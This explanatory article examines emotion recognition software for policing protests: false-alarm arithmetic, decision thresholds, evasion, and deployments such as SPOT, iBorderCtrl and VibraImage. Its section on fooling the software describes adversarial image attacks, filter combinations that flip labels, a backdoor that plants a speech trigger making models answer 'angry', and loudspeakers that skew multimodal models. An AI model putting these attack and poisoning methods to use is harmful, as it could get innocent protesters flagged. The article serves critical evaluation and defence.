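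Once developers have measured an error that is the same at every event, they can subtract it. Errors that affect everyone at one event but change between events are harder to remove. If the score rises at four in the afternoon, the operator can't tell from the score alone whether the crowd is getting angrier or the lower sun is affecting the reading. To estimate r properly, researchers would need self-reports from many people at many demonstrations.

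### From angry crowds to violent protests

Police would mostly want the software to warn them of violence. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 protests turn violent, and that the alarm goes off at 80 per cent of those (its sensitivity) and stays silent at 80 per cent of the rest (its specificity). Both rates are generous, given how uncertain the link between anger and violence is.

The alarm goes off at 8 of the 10 violent protests and 198 of the 990 peaceful ones, so 8 of 206 alarms, or 3.9 per cent, are right. The alarm still has some value, since the chance of violence is almost 4 per cent after an alarm, compared with 1 per cent overall, and only 2 of the 794 protests without an alarm turn violent. But for half the alarms to be right at the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to be about 99.2 per cent.

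That calculation assumes one reading per protest, but a camera over a square would produce readings all afternoon. Suppose the software takes a reading every half hour during a three-hour event, each with the same 80 per cent sensitivity and specificity. If the errors are independent, a peaceful protest has only a 26 per cent chance (0.8⁶) of producing no alarm in six readings. About 730 of the 990 peaceful protests would then set off at least one alarm, as would practically all 10 violent ones. About 1.35 per cent of the protests with an alarm would turn violent, barely more than the 1 per cent among all protests.

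Better software doesn't necessarily help if it also takes readings more often. With 99 per cent specificity and a reading every minute, about 84 per cent of peaceful protests would still set off an alarm. The real number would be lower because consecutive readings share many of their errors. A developer could require several high readings in a row, which would remove brief random errors but not errors caused by an hour of glare.

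### What real protest counts change

The assumed base rate of 1 per cent is within the range of published figures, but that range is very wide. The lowest figure comes from the *United States and Canada Overview* (2026) by ACLED, which records conflict and protest worldwide. It reports violence in at least two of the more than 2,400 "No Kings" protests against President Trump on 28 March 2026. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which tracks US protests, recorded injuries or property damage at no more than five of 4,770 anti-Trump protests in April and May 2025, according to Waging Nonviolence (2025). *An Empirical Overview of Recent Pro-Palestine Protests at U.S. Schools*, from Harvard's Ash Center, reports 33 days with property damage out of more than 3,700 days of campus protest.

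The protests of 2020 had higher rates. The Christian Science Monitor's *BLM and Floyd protests were largely peaceful, data confirms* cites Consortium data showing property damage at 3.3 per cent of protests between May 2020 and June 2021. Mansoor (2020), in *93% of Black Lives Matter Protests Have Been Peaceful*, reports ACLED's finding that more than 93 per cent of over 7,750 demonstrations were peaceful. Raleigh (2026), in *Raleigh Report*, states that riots made up 11.3 per cent of more than a million protests and riots worldwide over about six years.

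The last column of the table applies the same illustrative 80 per cent sensitivity and specificity, with one reading per protest.

| Protests | Source | Base rate | Alarms that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Kings, March 2026 | ACLED | At least 0.08% | At least 0.3% |
| Anti-Trump, April–May 2025 | Waging Nonviolence | At most 0.1% | At most 0.4% |
| US campuses, protest days | Harvard's Ash Center | 0.9% | 3.5% |
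| US, May 2020–June 2021 | The Christian Science Monitor | 3.3% | 12% |
| Black Lives Matter, 2020 | Mansoor | Under 7% | Under 23% |
| Worldwide, about six years | Raleigh | 11.3% | 34% |

Even at the highest of these rates, about two alarms in three would be false. That rate is also too high for this purpose, because Raleigh's riots include mob violence that may never have been part of a protest. But some kinds of protest turn violent more often than average. Raleigh reports that 14.7 per cent of protests over public services such as water and electricity did, and at that rate 41 per cent of alarms would be right. The Consortium relies on media reports, which probably miss many small, quiet protests, so its figures may overstate how common violence is.

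Commanders often know things that change the base rate. The two violent incidents that ACLED describes on 28 March were at sites connected with ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, and the one in Portland was at night. If one in five night-time protests at such sites turned violent (an invented figure), half of the alarms there would be right. Most of that improvement would come from knowing the time and place, which doesn't require emotion recognition. In Los Angeles, the people who threw rocks and bottles had broken away from a crowd of more than 100,000, so they would hardly have affected its average mood.

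These counts also include violence that a crowd's mood might not predict. Chenoweth and Pressman, in *Summer’s BLM protests weren’t as violent as portrayed*, write that police or counter-protesters were reportedly responsible for much of the violence in 2020.

### How likely violence must be before police act

An alarm that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on if the response is mild and the danger is serious. Let benefit be the good that an action does when violence really was coming, and harm the damage it does when it wasn't. If p is the probability of violence, acting is worthwhile on average when p × benefit is greater than (1 − p) × harm. Rearranged, this means that:

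p must exceed harm ÷ (harm + benefit)

Suppose the benefit of moving an ambulance closer before a violent protest is 50 times the waste of moving it before a peaceful one. The threshold is then 1 ÷ 51, or about 2 per cent. The 1 per cent base rate is below it and the 3.9 per cent after an alarm is above it, so here the alarm should change the decision. If the benefit of dispersing a crowd when necessary is only four times the harm of doing so unnecessarily, the threshold is 20 per cent, far above 3.9 per cent. At 3.9 per cent, an action is justified only if its benefit is at least 25 times its harm.

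People will disagree about these values because there is no agreed way to weigh a broken jaw against a lost afternoon of lawful protest. Applying the rule at least requires commanders to state their assumptions. The estimated benefit must also account for the chance that the action fails. If riot officers are as likely to start a fight as to prevent one, the benefit may be zero or negative, and no probability of violence would justify sending them.

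This harm also occurs when nobody uses an algorithm. Harvard's Ash Center examined about 12,000 US protest events and found that police used tear gas or other chemical irritants at 292. At least 126 of those involved no property damage or injuries to police. Police might say that the gas prevented damage at some of them, but the counts aren't enough to tell whether it did.

### When a closer look helps

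Defenders of the software can reply that an alarm would never send in riot officers by itself, but would only prompt someone to take a closer look. A closer look takes little effort, so a low probability of violence is enough to justify it. This reply is good but limited. In the illustration, an operator who checks the 206 protests with alarms looks at about a fifth of all protests and finds 8 of the 10 violent ones. That would help a force that can't watch every protest.

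The value of the second look depends on whether the operator's errors are independent of the software's. Suppose the operator also has 80 per cent sensitivity and specificity. If the errors are independent, the operator confirms on average 6.4 of the 8 correct alarms and 39.6 of the 198 false ones, so about 14 per cent of confirmed alarms are right. Another independent check of the same quality would raise this to 39 per cent but would miss more violent protests. If the operator instead makes exactly the same mistakes as the software, the operator confirms all 206 alarms and the share that are right stays at 3.9 per cent.

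An operator who views the same glare-lit footage as the software is likely to share many of its errors. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) notes that people who decide independently still tend to rely on similar information, which can make their errors correlate. Telling the operator that the software has flagged the crowd as angry could make shared errors even more likely.

Using a second AI model as the checker has the same weakness. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families on judging how pairs of sentences were related. Their errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong. The models were older than today's and the task involved text,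 so the figures may not apply to crowd footage, but a police force shouldn't assume that two models from different companies make different mistakes.

A closer look after an alarm works best when it brings in a different kind of evidence. A liaison officer can ask people what is bothering them, and an operator can look for acts, such as someone handing out bottles to throw. Such an act is much better evidence of danger than the mood score that prompted the search. If the operator finds nothing, the alarm should lapse, which requires a commander willing to overrule the software and risk blame if violence follows.

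The closer look must also be harmless to the people being watched. Zooming in with a camera may be harmless, though some protesters would object even to that. Sending officers to question all 165 scowling people is not, because the questioning is itself a stop and 147 of those people aren't angry.

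## How emotion recognition can be fooled

The calculations so far assumed that nobody was trying to fool the software. People can mislead it by controlling or covering their faces, by altering the digital image before the software analyses it, by tampering with the data the software learns from, or by making someone else's crowd look or sound hostile. Most of the experiments below tested one face or voice at a time, and many were entirely digital, so a high success rate doesn't mean the same trick would work in a public square.

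### Keeping a straight face

Hiding a feeling takes no technical skill. In *Automatic Facial Coding Versus Electromyography of Mimicked, Passive and Inhibited Facial Response*, Höfling (2019) showed 64 people pictures of happy, neutral and angry faces. Some mimicked the expressions, others just looked, and the rest tried to suppress any reaction. A camera filmed them for FaceReader, a commercial emotion recognition program, while sensors recorded the muscles that raise the corners of the mouth and draw the brows together.

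When people mimicked the pictures, FaceReader and the sensors both distinguished all the emotions. In the other two groups, the sensors still picked up clear differences, but FaceReader detected no change. Suppression may not explain this, because FaceReader did no better with people who weren't hiding anything. Their reactions were probably too faint for video. The experiment therefore can't show that a furious person could fool a camera. However, FaceReader registered deliberate expressions and missed spontaneous ones, which is close to the opposite of what the police need.

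Some researchers hope to detect concealed feelings from micro-expressions, brief facial movements that escape a person's control. To collect examples for the *CASME II* dataset, researchers showed video clips to 35 people, of whom 18 tried to keep a neutral face throughout and 17 suppressed an expression once they noticed it. Some movements did escape, but the participants were facing a screen and avoiding body movement. An experimenter also watched each face live to note habitual twitches and later confirmed them with the participant, which nobody could do for three thousand marchers.

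### Masks, scarves and sunglasses

A protester may wear a mask to avoid identification, or because of a cold. The camera records the same covered face either way.

Masks make some expressions harder to recognise than others. In *How facial masks alter the interaction of gaze direction, head orientation*, overall recognition fell by almost 10 per cent, with losses of about 15 per cent for anger and 30 per cent for sadness, while recognition of neutral faces improved slightly. This suggests that masks mostly hide anger, but they can also make other expressions look angry. *Masked emotions* describes an experiment by Carbon in which people mistook disgust for anger almost 40 per cent of the time when faces were masked, and 2 per cent when they weren't. In *COVID-19 masks*, a mask made happiness harder to recognise, while a scarf did not. Masks could therefore hide the clearest visible sign that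 a crowd is cheerful.

Software must find a face before it can classify its expression. In *Analysis of face detection, face landmarking, and face recognition performance* (2022), masks lowered the accuracy of two face detectors by 0.21 and 0.24, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A crowd's emotion score may therefore leave out many of the people wearing masks.

The survey *Facial Expression Analysis under Partial Occlusion* (2018) found that covering the mouth reduced software's accuracy more than covering the eyes did for anger, fear, happiness and sadness. Human observers in *Impact of face masks and sunglasses on emotion recognition in South Koreans*, however, recognised fear least well when sunglasses covered the eyes, so an operator and a program could make different mistakes about the same frightened crowd. *Facial Expressions Analysis Under Occlusions Based on Specificities of Facial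 Motion Propagation* (2019) presents a method that tracks movement across the face and works fairly well with most coverings, but its accuracy also dropped significantly when the lower face was hidden.

### Small, distant and blurred faces

Studies of identification show how quickly faces lose detail with distance. *Eight Years of Face Recognition Research* (2022) compares systems on surveillance images taken at three distances. One of the best systems missed no matches at the shortest distance and about 65 per cent at the longest, where a face was about 20 pixels high. People don't necessarily notice when an image has too little detail to judge. King (2025), in *Peepers & Pixels*, found that when only five pixels separated a face's pupils, people were right 35.9 per cent of the time, no better than chance, yet their average confidence was 70.7 per cent. These figures can't be applied directly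 to emotion, because a broad smile may be easier to recognise in a blurred image than a person's identity.

*Emotion Diffusion Classifier with Adaptive Margin Discrepancy Training for Facial Expression Recognition* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared three leading emotion recognition programs with the team's own, EmoDC. The team trained all four on clean photographs of single faces, then tested them on photographs degraded by noise (random speckle), blur or deliberate tampering. The table gives the percentage of faces classified correctly.

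| Program | Clean | Heaviest noise | Heaviest blur | Tampering, 50 queries | Most damaging tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APViT | 91.98 | 70.70 | 38.56 | 69.62 | 16.46 |
| POSTER | 92.05 | 46.22 | 78.10 | 71.15 | 33.83 |
| POSTER++ | 92.21 | 35.72 | 78.06 | 71.09 | 26.11 |
| EmoDC | 90.12 | 84.19 | 76.50 | 82.72 | 72.33 |

The three leading programs are almost equally accurate on clean photographs, the only kind most benchmarks use. Of the three, APViT handled noise best and blur worst. A police force that tested only for noise might buy it, then find its readings unreliable when rain on the lens blurred the image.

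### Small changes to a digital image

The last two columns of the table come from adversarial attacks, which are changes to an image designed to alter a classifier's output. Because a classifier outputs the emotion with the highest score, an attacker looks for many slight changes that each raise the score of a wrong emotion or lower the score of the right one. Together, these changes can alter the output while a human viewer notices little.

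How well an attack works depends on what the attacker knows about the program. An attack that used 50 queries per image, without knowledge of the programs' internal workings, reduced the accuracy of the three leading programs to about 70 per cent. The most damaging attack used the programs' internal calculations and reduced their accuracy to between 16 and 34 per cent.

*Lie to Me* (Baia, Biondi and colleagues, 2022) used a cruder method that requires no inside knowledge of the classifier. The researchers combined ordinary photo filters, such as those on Instagram, and used a search program to choose the combination for each picture. Combinations of three filters changed the label on 73 of 80 faces that an emotion classifier had labelled correctly, and combinations of five changed it on 77. They wanted to protect people's privacy, but the errors could also harm people, since more than half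 of the neutral faces were relabelled "sad". Most of the altered pictures scored low on a measure of similarity to the originals, so the changes were visible, though the researchers said the pictures looked natural.

Both experiments were purely digital. To use such methods against a street camera, someone would have to alter the video before it reached the software, which a hacker or an insider might manage but an ordinary protester could not. The methods are easier to use if the police analyse photographs posted online, because people can filter those before posting them.

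Attacks can also work in front of a real camera. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face* (2024) reports 88 per cent success against a face recognition system that included a check for fake faces. Fooling a system that identifies people is a different task from changing the mood a system infers from a moving crowd under changing light.

Vision-language models are also vulnerable because many products share the same freely available image-processing component. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), researchers with full access to that component made a model describe a tank as an ambulance. The test was digital and did not involve emotion, but it suggests that an attacker could prepare a deceptive image without access to the police's system.

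### Tampering with the training data

Attackers can also tamper with the software's training data. In a backdoor attack, they add a hidden signal, such as a faint sound, to some of the training examples and give those examples the same false label. The software learns to associate the signal with that label. It then behaves normally on inputs without the signal but tends to give the false label to inputs that contain it.

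*Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning* (Huang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) tested four speech emotion recognition models that had been tampered with so that a short, quiet snippet of computer-generated speech would make them answer "angry". When the snippet was present, the models answered "angry" for 96 per cent of Arabic recordings, 80 per cent of French, 53 per cent of Mandarin and 83 per cent of English. Accuracy on untouched recordings fell by only about two percentage points on average, so an ordinary benchmark test would probably not reveal the tampering.

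These success rates look less alarming given that the researchers had tampered with 60 per cent of the training examples. An attacker who controlled that much of the data would have little need for a subtle attack. The rates also include recordings that were already angry, which matters most for the Arabic collection because it has only three emotions. The researchers also added the signal directly to the audio files rather than playing it to a microphone in a noisy street.

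Developers of group-emotion systems often collect their material from YouTube and web searches, so they may use clips that anyone could have uploaded. But an uploader usually can't label a clip "angry", because annotators assign the labels. A contractor who supplies the labels could do more damage than an uploader.

### Making a peaceful crowd look or sound hostile

Opponents who want a march broken up could fool the software without tampering with it, by playing recorded screaming near the microphones or letting off smoke beside the marchers. The cameras and microphones would accurately record the sound and smoke, but the software would wrongly attribute them to the marchers.

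Experiments in which sound and picture conflict give some idea of how easily emotion recognition might be fooled. Han, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Bridging Emotion Conflicts for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning*, assembled 1,500 film and television clips. In a third of them only the picture matched the true emotion, in another third only the sound did, and in the rest both did. Emotion-LLaMA, a leading emotion model, scored 12 per cent lower on the clips where only the picture matched than on those where only the sound did. The model represents the sound as a single unit of input and the picture as 256, and it gave the sound unit far more weight. When the researchers copied the sound unit until the numbers matched, the model relied more on the picture instead.

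How easily a loudspeaker can fool a model may therefore depend on a design detail that police buyers are unlikely to ask about. The result calls for some caution. Emotion-LLaMA's own answers helped sort the clips into groups, although three people checked the labels, and the clips were edited recordings of actors.

*Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) found that models made more errors when a speaker's words and tone disagreed, in both spontaneous and acted speech. Protesters who cheerfully sing insults at a minister produce this conflict. *Adversarial Machine Learning And Speech Emotion Recognition* (2018) misled a speech classifier by adding everyday background noise to recordings, and such noise is common on streets.

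A crowd is harder to misread through faked expressions than one person is, provided the program gives every face equal weight, because thousands of people can't coordinate an expression. If 30 people in a crowd of 3,000 fake anger and raise their anger scores from 20 to 80, the crowd's average rises by only 0.6 points.

Many programs don't weight faces equally. In the attention calculation that Zhu and colleagues use, a face that scores 5 for relevance gets about 60 per cent of the weight if the other 99 faces score 0. These scores are invented, and a well-trained program might seldom produce such a gap. Sound and scenery are a bigger problem because the whole crowd shares them. Suppose a program gives half the weight to faces and half to sound, and both score 20 for anger. A loudspeaker that raises the sound score to 90 raises the total from 20 to 55, whatever the crowd's size. A crowd's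 size therefore makes it hard to disguise a furious crowd as calm, but gives much less protection against making a calm crowd seem furious.

### What defences cost

In adversarial training, developers add tampered examples with the correct labels to the training data, so that the software learns to ignore the tampering. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) notes that this takes a lot of computing and significantly lowers accuracy on untampered data.

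EmoDC instead adapts an image-generating model and checks which emotion label best accounts for the whole picture, which makes it less dependent on a few revealing details. Under the most damaging attack, it was right 72 per cent of the time, more than twice as often as the best of the three leading programs. On clean images, it was about two percentage points less accurate than the others, or about three in the faster version the researchers used for the tampering tests. Even that version is slower than the other programs. At the speeds Dong and colleagues measured, it would need almost a minute and a half to process 3,000 faces, compared with 16 seconds for POSTER++.

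Combining face, voice and words does not by default protect a system from being fooled, because an attacker may not have to fake all of them. Yang and colleagues found that tampering with one of three inputs could outweigh the two that were intact. *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?* (2021), a study of event recognition, likewise found that combining sound with video sometimes made performance worse.

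Yang and colleagues trained a model to detect the input that doesn't match the others and leave it out. This did not reduce accuracy on clean data. Under attack, it improved results by 20 to 48 per cent for detecting objects, but by only 1.6 to 6.7 per cent for judging whether a speaker's opinion was positive or negative. The second gain may be smaller because a camera and a depth sensor should agree about where a car is, whereas an honest person's face and words often don't match. Leaving out the input that differs may then remove the only correct one.

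Retraining helps programs identify people wearing masks. In *Analysis of face detection, face landmarking, and face recognition performance*, it raised one program's accuracy on masked faces from 0.867 to 0.952. Emotion may be harder to recognize, because much of an expression is in the mouth and retraining can't recover what the mask hides.

### Who gains from deception

People who plan violence have the strongest reason to look calm. Suppose ten of the three thousand demonstrators plan an attack, and that 30 per cent of them would scowl if they made no effort to hide it, compared with 5 per cent of everyone else. A perfect scowl detector would flag about 153 people, including three attackers. If the attackers control their faces so that they scowl only as often as everyone else, the detector would flag about 150 people, including an average of 0.5 attackers. Being flagged is then no evidence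 that someone is dangerous. If the attackers scowl less often than everyone else, a scowl is slight evidence that someone is not an attacker.

The other 149 or so people are still flagged. They may be angry about the issue they are marching about, and because they have no plan to conceal, they have little reason to control their expressions. Software that is easy to fool therefore shifts suspicion from people who prepare to fool it to everyone else.

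This argument is weaker for unplanned violence. Someone who loses their temper when a friend is knocked over won't have rehearsed a neutral expression, so an alarm might still give some warning. But when most of the crowd is cheerful, the average would hide a few prepared attackers.

### Changing one's behaviour for the camera

Peaceful protesters may also control their expressions if they know that software is analysing them. Some might smile for the camera, cover their faces, stand at the back or stay at home. Organisers might drop the angriest chants to keep the crowd's anger score down. Wearing a mask offers little protection if officers treat masked people as suspicious, and some places restrict masks at demonstrations.

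If marchers learned to look content, the software would become less accurate, because its training pictures show people who weren't adjusting their expressions for it. The protest would also be weaker, since marchers show anger partly so that a government can see how strongly they feel, and a crowd that looks content is easier to ignore. This would happen even if the software never raised a false alarm, and even if the police had switched it off without telling anyone.

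It is hard to say how many people would react this way. Protesters already march past cameras and officers who judge their mood by eye, and they still shout. Emotion recognition might add little to that pressure, or it might add a lot because people can't tell which expression will count against them. Researchers could compare marches with and without signs announcing the software, and survey both people who came and people who stayed away.

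## What happened when police and border agencies used it

Government agencies were acting on strangers' apparent emotions well before most of the software described so far existed. They have mostly judged one person at a time, in airport queues and interrogation rooms, and only occasionally crowds. The table ranks the main cases by the quality of the evidence about them, not by how well the method worked, and runs from a government audit down to a vendor's marketing.

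| Case | Inferred state | Input | Possible consequence | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOT, US airports | Stress, fear, deception | Behaviour and appearance, watched by officers | Search, police referral, arrest | Government audit |
| VibraImage, Russia and East Asia | Aggression, tension and others | Head movements on video | Questioning, refusal of entry, detention | University comparison with psychological tests |
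| Audio aggression detectors | Aggression | Sound | Alert to staff or police | Journalists' tests |
| iBorderCtrl, EU borders | Lying | Facial movements | Closer checks | Small developers' test, one journalist's test |
| Chinese police products | Emotions, tension | Face, body, voice, pulse | Questioning, arrest | Companies' figures, local news |
| Stratumseind, Eindhoven | Aggression | Sound, alongside other sensors | Alert to police | Press reports |
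| Network Rail, Britain | Happiness, sadness, anger | Faces | None known for passengers | Released documents, disputed by the company |
| Fivecast Onyx, US border agency | Emotions in writing | Online posts | Unclear | Vendor's marketing |

### Behaviour detection at US airports

The best-documented case relied on human observers rather than emotion recognition software. Under its Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT) programme, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had officers watch airport queues for behaviour that suggested stress, fear or deception. When a passenger showed enough of it, officers pulled them aside for extra screening, including of their hand luggage. If officers then noticed more signs, or a document that looked forged, they called the police, who could make an arrest. TSA first tried this in 2003. By 2012 it had about 3,000 such officers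 at 176 airports and had spent about $900 million on the programme since 2007.

*Aviation Security* (2013), an audit by the US Congress's Government Accountability Office, concluded that the available evidence did not support using behavioural signs to identify people who threaten aviation. The auditors drew on four meta-analyses covering more than 400 studies and reported that people recognised deception 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Studies of this kind often ask ordinary people to spot unimportant lies, so one could argue that trained officers facing real smugglers would do better.

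A study by the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, seemed to support this argument. It found that SPOT identified "high-risk" passengers substantially more often than random selection did. But the officers knew which passengers they had chosen at random, and an officer who believes in SPOT may search the passengers it flags more thoroughly. The study also began with 24 airports and added another 18 more than seven months later, even though the mix of passengers changes over the year. GAO considered the results inconclusive, though the department's scientists thought the flaws were minor.

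Even a flawless version would not have singled out attackers, because "high-risk" included people with fraudulent documents. Someone with a forged passport has a reason to be nervous but probably no plan to attack an aircraft.

Twenty-one of the 25 officers GAO interviewed said some of the signs were subjective, and referral rates varied significantly between airports. Software could remove that variation by applying the same rule everywhere, but this would not make referrals more accurate if the signs are uninformative.

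A 2008 study for the Department of Defense, cited in the audit and quoted in Techdirt's *TSA's $1 Billion 'Behavioral Detection' Program* (2013), found no compelling evidence that human observers can detect fear or nervousness from a distance in working conditions. It also found no scientific evidence that such signals reveal what someone intends to do. The second finding is the bigger problem for software, because a better sensor might detect fear more accurately without making fear a better sign of intent.

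The lack of clear criteria also left room for prejudice. SPOT officers told The New York Times that colleagues pulled people aside for being Hispanic, or for being Black and wearing expensive clothes, according to *Emotional Entanglement* (2021), a study of China's emotion recognition market by the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19.

GAO had already found in 2010 that TSA introduced SPOT nationwide without first validating its scientific basis. In a 2017 follow-up audit, it found no valid evidence for 28 of the 36 behavioural signs in TSA's revised list. Wright (2020), in *Suspect AI*, writes that both GAO and the Department of Homeland Security had ruled SPOT ineffective in 2013. That goes further than the 2013 audit, which found that nobody had shown SPOT to be effective. The department disputed that finding.

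### A virtual border guard

iBorderCtrl automated a similar idea. The EU put €4.5 million into the project, which tested a lie detector on travellers in Hungary, Greece and Latvia until 2019. According to Meyer (2018), in *AI Lie Detector?*, travellers first uploaded their passport, visa and proof of funds from home, then answered questions from a computer-generated border guard. A webcam recorded their faces while they did so, and software looked for tiny movements that supposedly betray a lie. The number of answers it judged false determined whether it rated the traveller a medium or high risk.

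AlgorithmWatch's *iBorderCtrl* lists a lighter workload and fewer "subjective errors by human agents" among the benefits the project's promoters promised. In the developers' own early test, published in 2018, about thirty volunteers acted out truthful or deceitful roles, and the software classified their answers correctly roughly three-quarters of the time. If it did as well with real travellers, and one in a hundred lied (an invented figure), about 3 per cent of the travellers it flagged as lying would be lying.

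In The Intercept's *We Tested Europe's New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019), a reporter tried the system before crossing from Serbia into Hungary and answered every question honestly. The system judged four of the 16 answers false, according to the article as quoted in Techdirt's *Europe's Latest Border Security Efforts Combines Junk Science With Lie Detectors*. A Hungarian policeman told the reporter that the result called for further checks, but nobody carried them out.

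One traveller's results can't establish an error rate. If the system wrongly rejects one honest answer in four, an honest traveller would have four answers rejected on average, as happened here. If it wrongly rejects only one in ten and the errors are independent, about 7 per cent of honest travellers would still have four or more rejected. In either case, the system rejected honest answers, which is the kind of error that matters most at a border, and the traveller had no obvious way to prove it wrong.

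The project's own assessments might have helped to settle how well iBorderCtrl worked. Patrick Breyer, then a German member of the European Parliament, asked the EU agency that funded the project for documents on its ethics, legality and results. The agency withheld many of them to protect the companies' commercial interests, and Breyer sued. In December 2021 the EU's General Court ordered the agency to reconsider some of its refusals, mainly for material that wasn't specific to the project's technology, but let it withhold much of the rest. The Court of Justice rejected Breyer's appeal in September 2023.

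### Scores from head movements

VibraImage is closer to crowd surveillance because it can run on ordinary camera footage without people knowing. Viktor Minkin, a Russian biometrics specialist, began developing it around 2000. It measures small movements of a person's head and converts them into scores for aggression, stress, suspiciousness and charm. According to Wright, security staff used it to look for suspects in crowds at the 2014 and 2018 Winter Olympics and the 2018 football World Cup. In Japan, the security company ALSOK used it at the 2016 G7 summit and at sporting events to pick out people it might turn away or detain. Chinese police have used it to select people for questioning.

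A director of the Japanese distributor tested Wright and reported an aggression score of 52.4, just above the normal range of 20 to 50. Wright did not feel aggressive, but the director concluded that Wright was probably very aggressive without knowing it. The director attributed unusual fluctuations in some of the other scores to a delicate temperament and added that some people score high the first time. Such explanations keep errors from counting against the software, because the aggression score could be treated as correct whether or not Wright felt aggressive.

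Wright found no reliable evidence that VibraImage works, and noted that many of its scientific supporters have commercial ties to companies that distribute it. A later article, *Let's not trust AI to profile people from their head vibrations*, mentions a study at Japan's Kagawa University that found almost no correlation between VibraImage's results and those of established psychological tests. If the two measure different things, VibraImage's defenders would still have to show what the head movements measure. Minkin replied that the system relies on understandable physics and physiology and on transparent equations, but transparency does not establish that the equations measure aggression.

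The list of famous venues shows only that the product sells. To judge how well it works, we would need to know how many people the guards questioned, how many of those were dangerous, and how many dangerous people they let pass without questioning.

### What Chinese companies sell to the police

ARTICLE 19 examined ten companies that offered emotion recognition to Chinese public security agencies. Seven suggested using it in interrogations. Others proposed it for "early warning" in stations, airports and border posts, where software would flag someone before anything happened. None of the ten suggested using it at demonstrations, though a tool that scans a station concourse could presumably also scan a march.

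The only quantified field result comes from a local news story. Police at Yiwu railway station, in eastern China, reportedly used a system from the company Alpha Hawkeye to apprehend 153 "criminals" in the year to October 2015. That is about three a week, and the story's headline was about someone who carried two identity cards. Without knowing how many alarms the system raised, nobody can tell what share of them were correct. It is also unclear how much emotion recognition contributed, because ARTICLE 19 found the company vague about whether its pilots used more than face recognition.

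Alpha Hawkeye says it monitors a "vestibular emotional reflex", which is also Minkin's term for the theory behind VibraImage. Both products have appeared in Zhejiang, the province that includes Yiwu, and in Inner Mongolia. They may be versions of the same technology, in which case the doubts about VibraImage would also apply to Alpha Hawkeye.

Miaodong, a vendor, says its interrogation software was right 50 per cent of the time before a police bureau shared recorded interrogations with the company, and 80 per cent afterwards. The claim means little unless readers know how the company determined what suspects really felt. Another vendor, Xinktech, had police officers help label more than 2,000 hours of video. Those labels record how suspects look to police officers, who may already think them guilty. Xinktech's system does, however, include contempt among its eight emotions, unlike most of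 the systems described earlier.

The output can also hide the emotional claim altogether. An interrogation platform from CM Cross rates tension as "normal", "moderate attention" or "additional inspection suggested". The last rating is a recommendation to act, and an officer who reads it doesn't have to consider whether tension is a sign of guilt, because the designers have already assumed that it is.

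The police research that ARTICLE 19 reviewed relies on that assumption. A paper from the Hubei Police Academy proposed training software on videos of criminals before and after their crimes, in order to find "dangerous people" with no criminal record. The theory is that people feel guilty before they commit a crime and can't fully hide it. Two researchers at Sichuan Police College proposed a similar system for the Tibetan border and expected it to expose supporters of Tibetan independence. They argued that it would be fairer to travellers because inspections would be quicker and fewer people would face a second one. That would benefit travellers if the software picked the right people, but this system would be used to find people with a particular political opinion.

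Chinese companies and police academies cite SPOT and iBorderCtrl as successes and leave out the criticism. A feature about Alpha Hawkeye claimed, without giving a source, that SPOT cost $20 per screening, compared with $0.80 for the company's own system. GAO's figures for 2011 and 2012 work out at about 31 cents for each passenger who walked past a SPOT officer. The cost per passenger pulled aside was much higher, so the comparison depends on what counts as a screening.

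Newer products measure more but don't solve this problem. Zhang reports that Tiandy, whose camera estimates the vital signs of six people at once, told visitors to the Beijing exhibition in June 2026 that the results were more than 90 per cent accurate. That figure comes from the company and concerns readings such as heart rate, which can't distinguish fear from anger. The screen marks abnormal readings in yellow or red, which could warn officers that a detainee is about to collapse. Tiandy also says that the technology can flag a detainee left unattended or an interrogation with only one officer present. These uses protect detainees and don't require guessing what they feel. However, other exhibitors made the much larger claim that their equipment could assess a suspect's risk level or "core motivation".

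### British trials that stopped short

In Britain, the evidence is mostly about what agencies planned. In August 2020, The Next Web's *British police to trial facial recognition system that detects your mood* reported that Lincolnshire Police would be able to search CCTV footage from Gainsborough for particular moods and facial expressions. The Home Office had agreed to pay, but ethical concerns delayed the pilot. A later announcement, the Lincolnshire Police and Crime Commissioner's *New, intelligent CCTV installed in Gainsborough thanks to Government funding*, describes a £250,000 project in which officers can search recordings by gender, age group, clothing or vehicle, but it doesn't mention mood. The force may have dropped that feature or not advertised it.

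It is less clear what happened in the railway trial. From 2022, Network Rail, the state-owned company that runs Britain's rail infrastructure, tested AI cameras at several large stations. When passengers crossed a virtual line near the ticket barriers, the system sent their pictures to Amazon's Rekognition software for analysis. The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained documents about the trial under freedom of information law (*UK train stations trialled Amazon emotion detection that could feed you adverts*, 2024). According to *Network Rail denies using AI cameras to detect passengers’ emotions* (Lancefield, 2024), the documents describe a system that could assess whether someone was happy, sad or angry. The company thought this might help it measure satisfaction and increase advertising revenue.

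Network Rail says that no analysis of emotions took place. But Security Today's *UK train stations tested CCTV cameras with emotion recognition tech* reports that the head of Purple Transform, a contractor on the trials, told WIRED that emotion recognition was discontinued during the tests and that no images were stored while it was active. The second account implies that the feature ran for a time. Perhaps it produced emotion labels that no one looked at, which would make both statements roughly true. No one seems to have stopped a passenger because of the labels. The case is still a warning, because the emotion feature came with a general image-analysis product, in a trial that also covered trespassing and bicycle theft.

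London Underground tried software at Willesden Green station that looked for up to 77 kinds of event, from discarded newspapers to aggressive behaviour, according to The Week's *How AI is used in UK train stations*. WIRED reported in 2024 that the team lacked the training data to detect aggression directly, so it set the software to raise an alert when someone lifted their arms. Staff could at least see from the footage why an alert had gone off. The arm-raising rule would flag most of the crowd at a demonstration or a football match.

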